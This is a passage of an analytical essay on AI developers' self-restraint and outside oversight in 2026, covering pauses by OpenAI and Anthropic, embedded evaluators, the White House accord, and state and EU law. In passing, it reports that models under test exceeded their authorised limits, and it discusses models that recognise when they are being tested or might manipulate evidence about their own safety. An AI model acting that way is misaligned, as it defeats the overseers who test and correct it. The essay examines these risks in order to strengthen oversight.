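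People disagree about whether the old pledge was ever binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now regard all such promises as worthless.

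The defenders seem right about the pledge's text, and the critics seem right about what people were led to believe. This difference hardly matters to anyone relying on the pledge, because a promise that its author can delete is evidence only of what the author intends at the time. Anthropic's intentions changed when its competitive position changed.

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but does not treat as firm commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal that the company completed in October, almost three months early. The goal, set in February, was to build an internal method that found at least as many serious jailbreaks of its chemical and biological filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic compared its automated system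 with bounties on its biological filters from April to September and declared success. It had announced the comparison in advance, so it could not simply choose a flattering one afterwards, but it also graded the result itself.

### What the companies held back in 2026

Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that models under test in 2026 exceeded their authorised limits at more than one company, so developers have to restrain the model as well. These incidents led to several of the year's pauses.

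On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, the company had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. OpenAI could therefore meet the condition by writing the missing standard itself and deciding that it had met it. Later in August, Axios reported that the company would revise its rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

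For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, restricting its advanced cyber functions to a small group.

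A second pause followed another incident in late September. OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards, which left the decision to OpenAI itself. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By the end of November OpenAI's help page listed a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the company was offering new models again.

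Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer. In the autumn it delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions). It moved more than 100 employees to safety work, and said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that small-scale research continues, and that Anthropic will wait longer if the improvements are not ready in January.

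Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

| Restraint | What the company stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
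| OpenAI, September | Other work with tools on its most capable models | To resume once OpenAI was confident in added safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI listed GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | Planned for January 2027, or later if safeguards are not ready |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new advanced models | Still in force when Amodei announced it on 30 November |

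### Whether this was self-restraint

There is a reasonable case that self-restraint worked. No American law required these pauses, and they slowed the companies in a close race. A six-week delay gives up half of a three-month lead. OpenAI dropped a flagship release because of its own tests, which is what a safety framework is supposed to make a company do. Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for an accident. Amodei also says that holding back its Mythos model from February to June probably gave up much of Anthropic's lead of several months.

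A company can also act faster than a regulator because it sees its own test results first and can stop a training run the same day. An outside body would have to learn of the problem, establish its authority to act and perhaps defend its decision in court. If an incident occurs during training, the developer may be the only party able to respond in time.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic's delay shows much less. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or can be sure when pre-training begins. Anthropic had already described a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. It listed its shares on 19 November and presented the delay as safety leadership eleven days later. Meanwhile, it kept selling new products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November.

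Tech Trenches concedes that the prospectus weakens part of this argument. A false statement to investors can lead to legal liability, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. Citing the products is also a poor objection, because the delay in pre-training was never meant to affect existing models. A better objection is that Anthropic chose the date, the conditions for ending the delay and the people who will decide whether it has met them.

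OpenAI's pauses have the same weakness. Its largest reinforcement-learning run restarted only six days before Astra's release began. OpenAI may have finished the necessary work or it may have hurried, and an outsider couldn't tell which from the sequence of events.

The public record is also selective. Companies announce models they hold back, but have little reason to announce that they released a model they should have held back. We can therefore infer from the six pauses that these companies will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but not how often they went ahead when a stricter judge would have stopped them.

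A restraint is most useful when the restrained party most wants to escape it. None of the pauses in 2026 tested that, because each company could have ended its pause at any time. Outsiders can reasonably infer at most that the managers of two companies took the danger seriously that year. Their successors, or the same people under more pressure from shareholders, might decide differently.

### Evaluators inside the building

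In his September essay, Amodei proposed making such decisions visible by having each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI promised something similar.

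The usual alternative is to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is inadequate. Some of the worst risks arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release. Many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and an evaluator could investigate this better with more information about how the model was trained. Apollo, which tests models for deception, is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if others accepted this argument. The first two reasons are still convincing, because a test of the finished model could not reveal either problem.

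Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six employees of METR, the non-profit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes this access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to the METR team much as they would to colleagues.

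METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The six METR evaluators may not share confidential work even with METR colleagues who work on other Anthropic projects.

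UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can also publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. A favourable report from the lowest tier is therefore weaker evidence, because Anthropic might have withheld consent for an unfavourable one.

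There is some evidence that METR will disagree with its host. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's Risk Reports while accepting that the risk was low. An evaluator with no independence would probably have left that criticism out. But the finding was fairly easy for Anthropic to accept, and nobody yet knows how the arrangement would hold up if METR reported that a major model was unsafe.

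Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders. METR is an independent organization working in an office that Anthropic provides, and no law requires Anthropic to keep it there. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous, it could publish that conclusion. The publicity could make a release damaging to Anthropic, especially now that it has shareholders, but Anthropic's management would still decide whether to go ahead.

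The Responsible Scaling Policy's rules for reviewing Risk Reports are weaker. They require an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves important information out of its public version. Anthropic decides whether the first condition holds, and its officers, board or trust decide whether the second does. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments can arrive more than five weeks after management has approved the report. Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum by having METR review several reports, and it hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees a report.

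Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the danger from misaligned models. Such a review can add useful criticism, since a model may well find errors that people missed. But it should provide little reassurance, because the assessment is about models like Claude, and Anthropic's own policy warns that capable systems might one day manipulate the evidence about their safety.

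### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments in four layers. Each company sets up internal controls and an internal team to check that they work. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the results and makes sure that any problems are fixed.

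The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial that cut false reports by about 80%. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Shared standards could make audits easier to compare, but the audited companies would be writing them.

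The board committee is the most promising layer, since directors have legal authority over managers and an outside auditor does not. But the directors owe duties to a company that profits from releasing models. The accord does not penalize a company that ignores its auditor or withdraws.

Trump announced a federal group called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. The group could recommend something stronger than the accord, but Trump's description of the accord as "self-policing" suggests that it may not.

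### State law and the European Commission

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives safety frameworks some legal force. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the state can fine them for breaking it. They can still weaken the framework, but within 30 days of any material change they must publish the new version and their reasons.

However, Anthropic meets this duty with a separate compliance document, not its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company whom Mowshowitz cites, says the compliance document is weaker and contains nothing binding about models used only inside Anthropic. If he is right, California enforces the less demanding of the company's two sets of promises.

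Two Californian bills from 2025 dealt with the auditors. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused. This would give developers a reason to seek certification, but if they could choose among several approved bodies, they would also have a reason to choose the most lenient. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would make a dishonest auditor easier to identify, but developers would still choose and pay their auditors.

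The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93 it can demand documents, examine a model directly or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Companies that refuse risk a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

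These powers mostly take effect after release. A developer does not need the Commission's permission to put a model on the European market, so a dangerous model could be in use for weeks before officials examine it. A recall also can't retrieve weights that users have downloaded. The Act largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally, which is where Apollo expects some of the worst risks.

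To use its powers, the Commission also has to know which models to examine. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can stop a release

| Outside check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Access | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic rules out financial dependence on it, but supplies the office and equipment | Close to that of an internal risk assessor | Anthropic |
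| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic, with its trust's approval | Open, but reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic | The report, with only legally necessary redactions | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Each company | Open, so presumably the company | Enough to assess its controls, with no common standard | The company |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The government, if the developer agrees to a test | The government | Whatever the developer agrees to | The developer |
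| European Commission | The Commission | The Commission | Documents and the model, including source code if necessary | The Commission, once the model is on the market |

Only the Commission meets all three conditions for independent calibration, since the developer does not choose or pay it and cannot overrule it. METR probably understands frontier models better and sees far more of Anthropic's work, but it depends on Anthropic's cooperation. European officials could narrow this gap in expertise and access by appointing experienced evaluators as their independent experts, provided those evaluators did not also depend on the developer.

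Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), propose four AI Assurance Levels that rank audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The higher levels need methods that do not fully exist yet.

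The levels rate the strength of an outsider's evidence, whereas the table shows its power over a release. An auditor could reach the second level and still have no power over a release, while a regulator with full legal authority might have only first-level evidence. A short visit could satisfy a law that required "an independent audit" without naming a level. METR has a continuing presence, but its team uses Anthropic's equipment and tools, so it would have difficulty ruling out a determined attempt by the company to hide something.

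Brundage and colleagues also discuss the risks of having the company under audit pay the auditor, and alternatives to that arrangement. One alternative is a common fund, but an auditor paid from it might still hesitate to offend a company that could later offer it research access or hire its staff.

### Amodei's proposal for a law

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would take some of these decisions away from companies, including Amodei's own. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. A government agency or a licensed third party would test the models and audit the company. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

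Amodei would also set a speed limit. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each model first. If a company produced such a model every four months, the wait would take up half to three-quarters of the time between models.

Anthropic is trying a voluntary version that lasts 14 days. During that time it may still use a new model for security and safety research, once it judges the model safe to use internally. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which research counts as safety work. The objection has merit, because a method for making a model follow instructions better may make it both safer and more useful for building the next one. Embedded evaluators could check how Anthropic makes these decisions, which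 would be a good early test of their access.

Under the law, a company could no longer end a pause just by changing its mind, which was the main weakness of the 2026 pauses. But the regulator's independence would depend on the details. Mowshowitz reports that an earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden much state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei's essay is more favourable to the states. He would let them set stricter rules than the federal minimum in many areas, and would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the rules.
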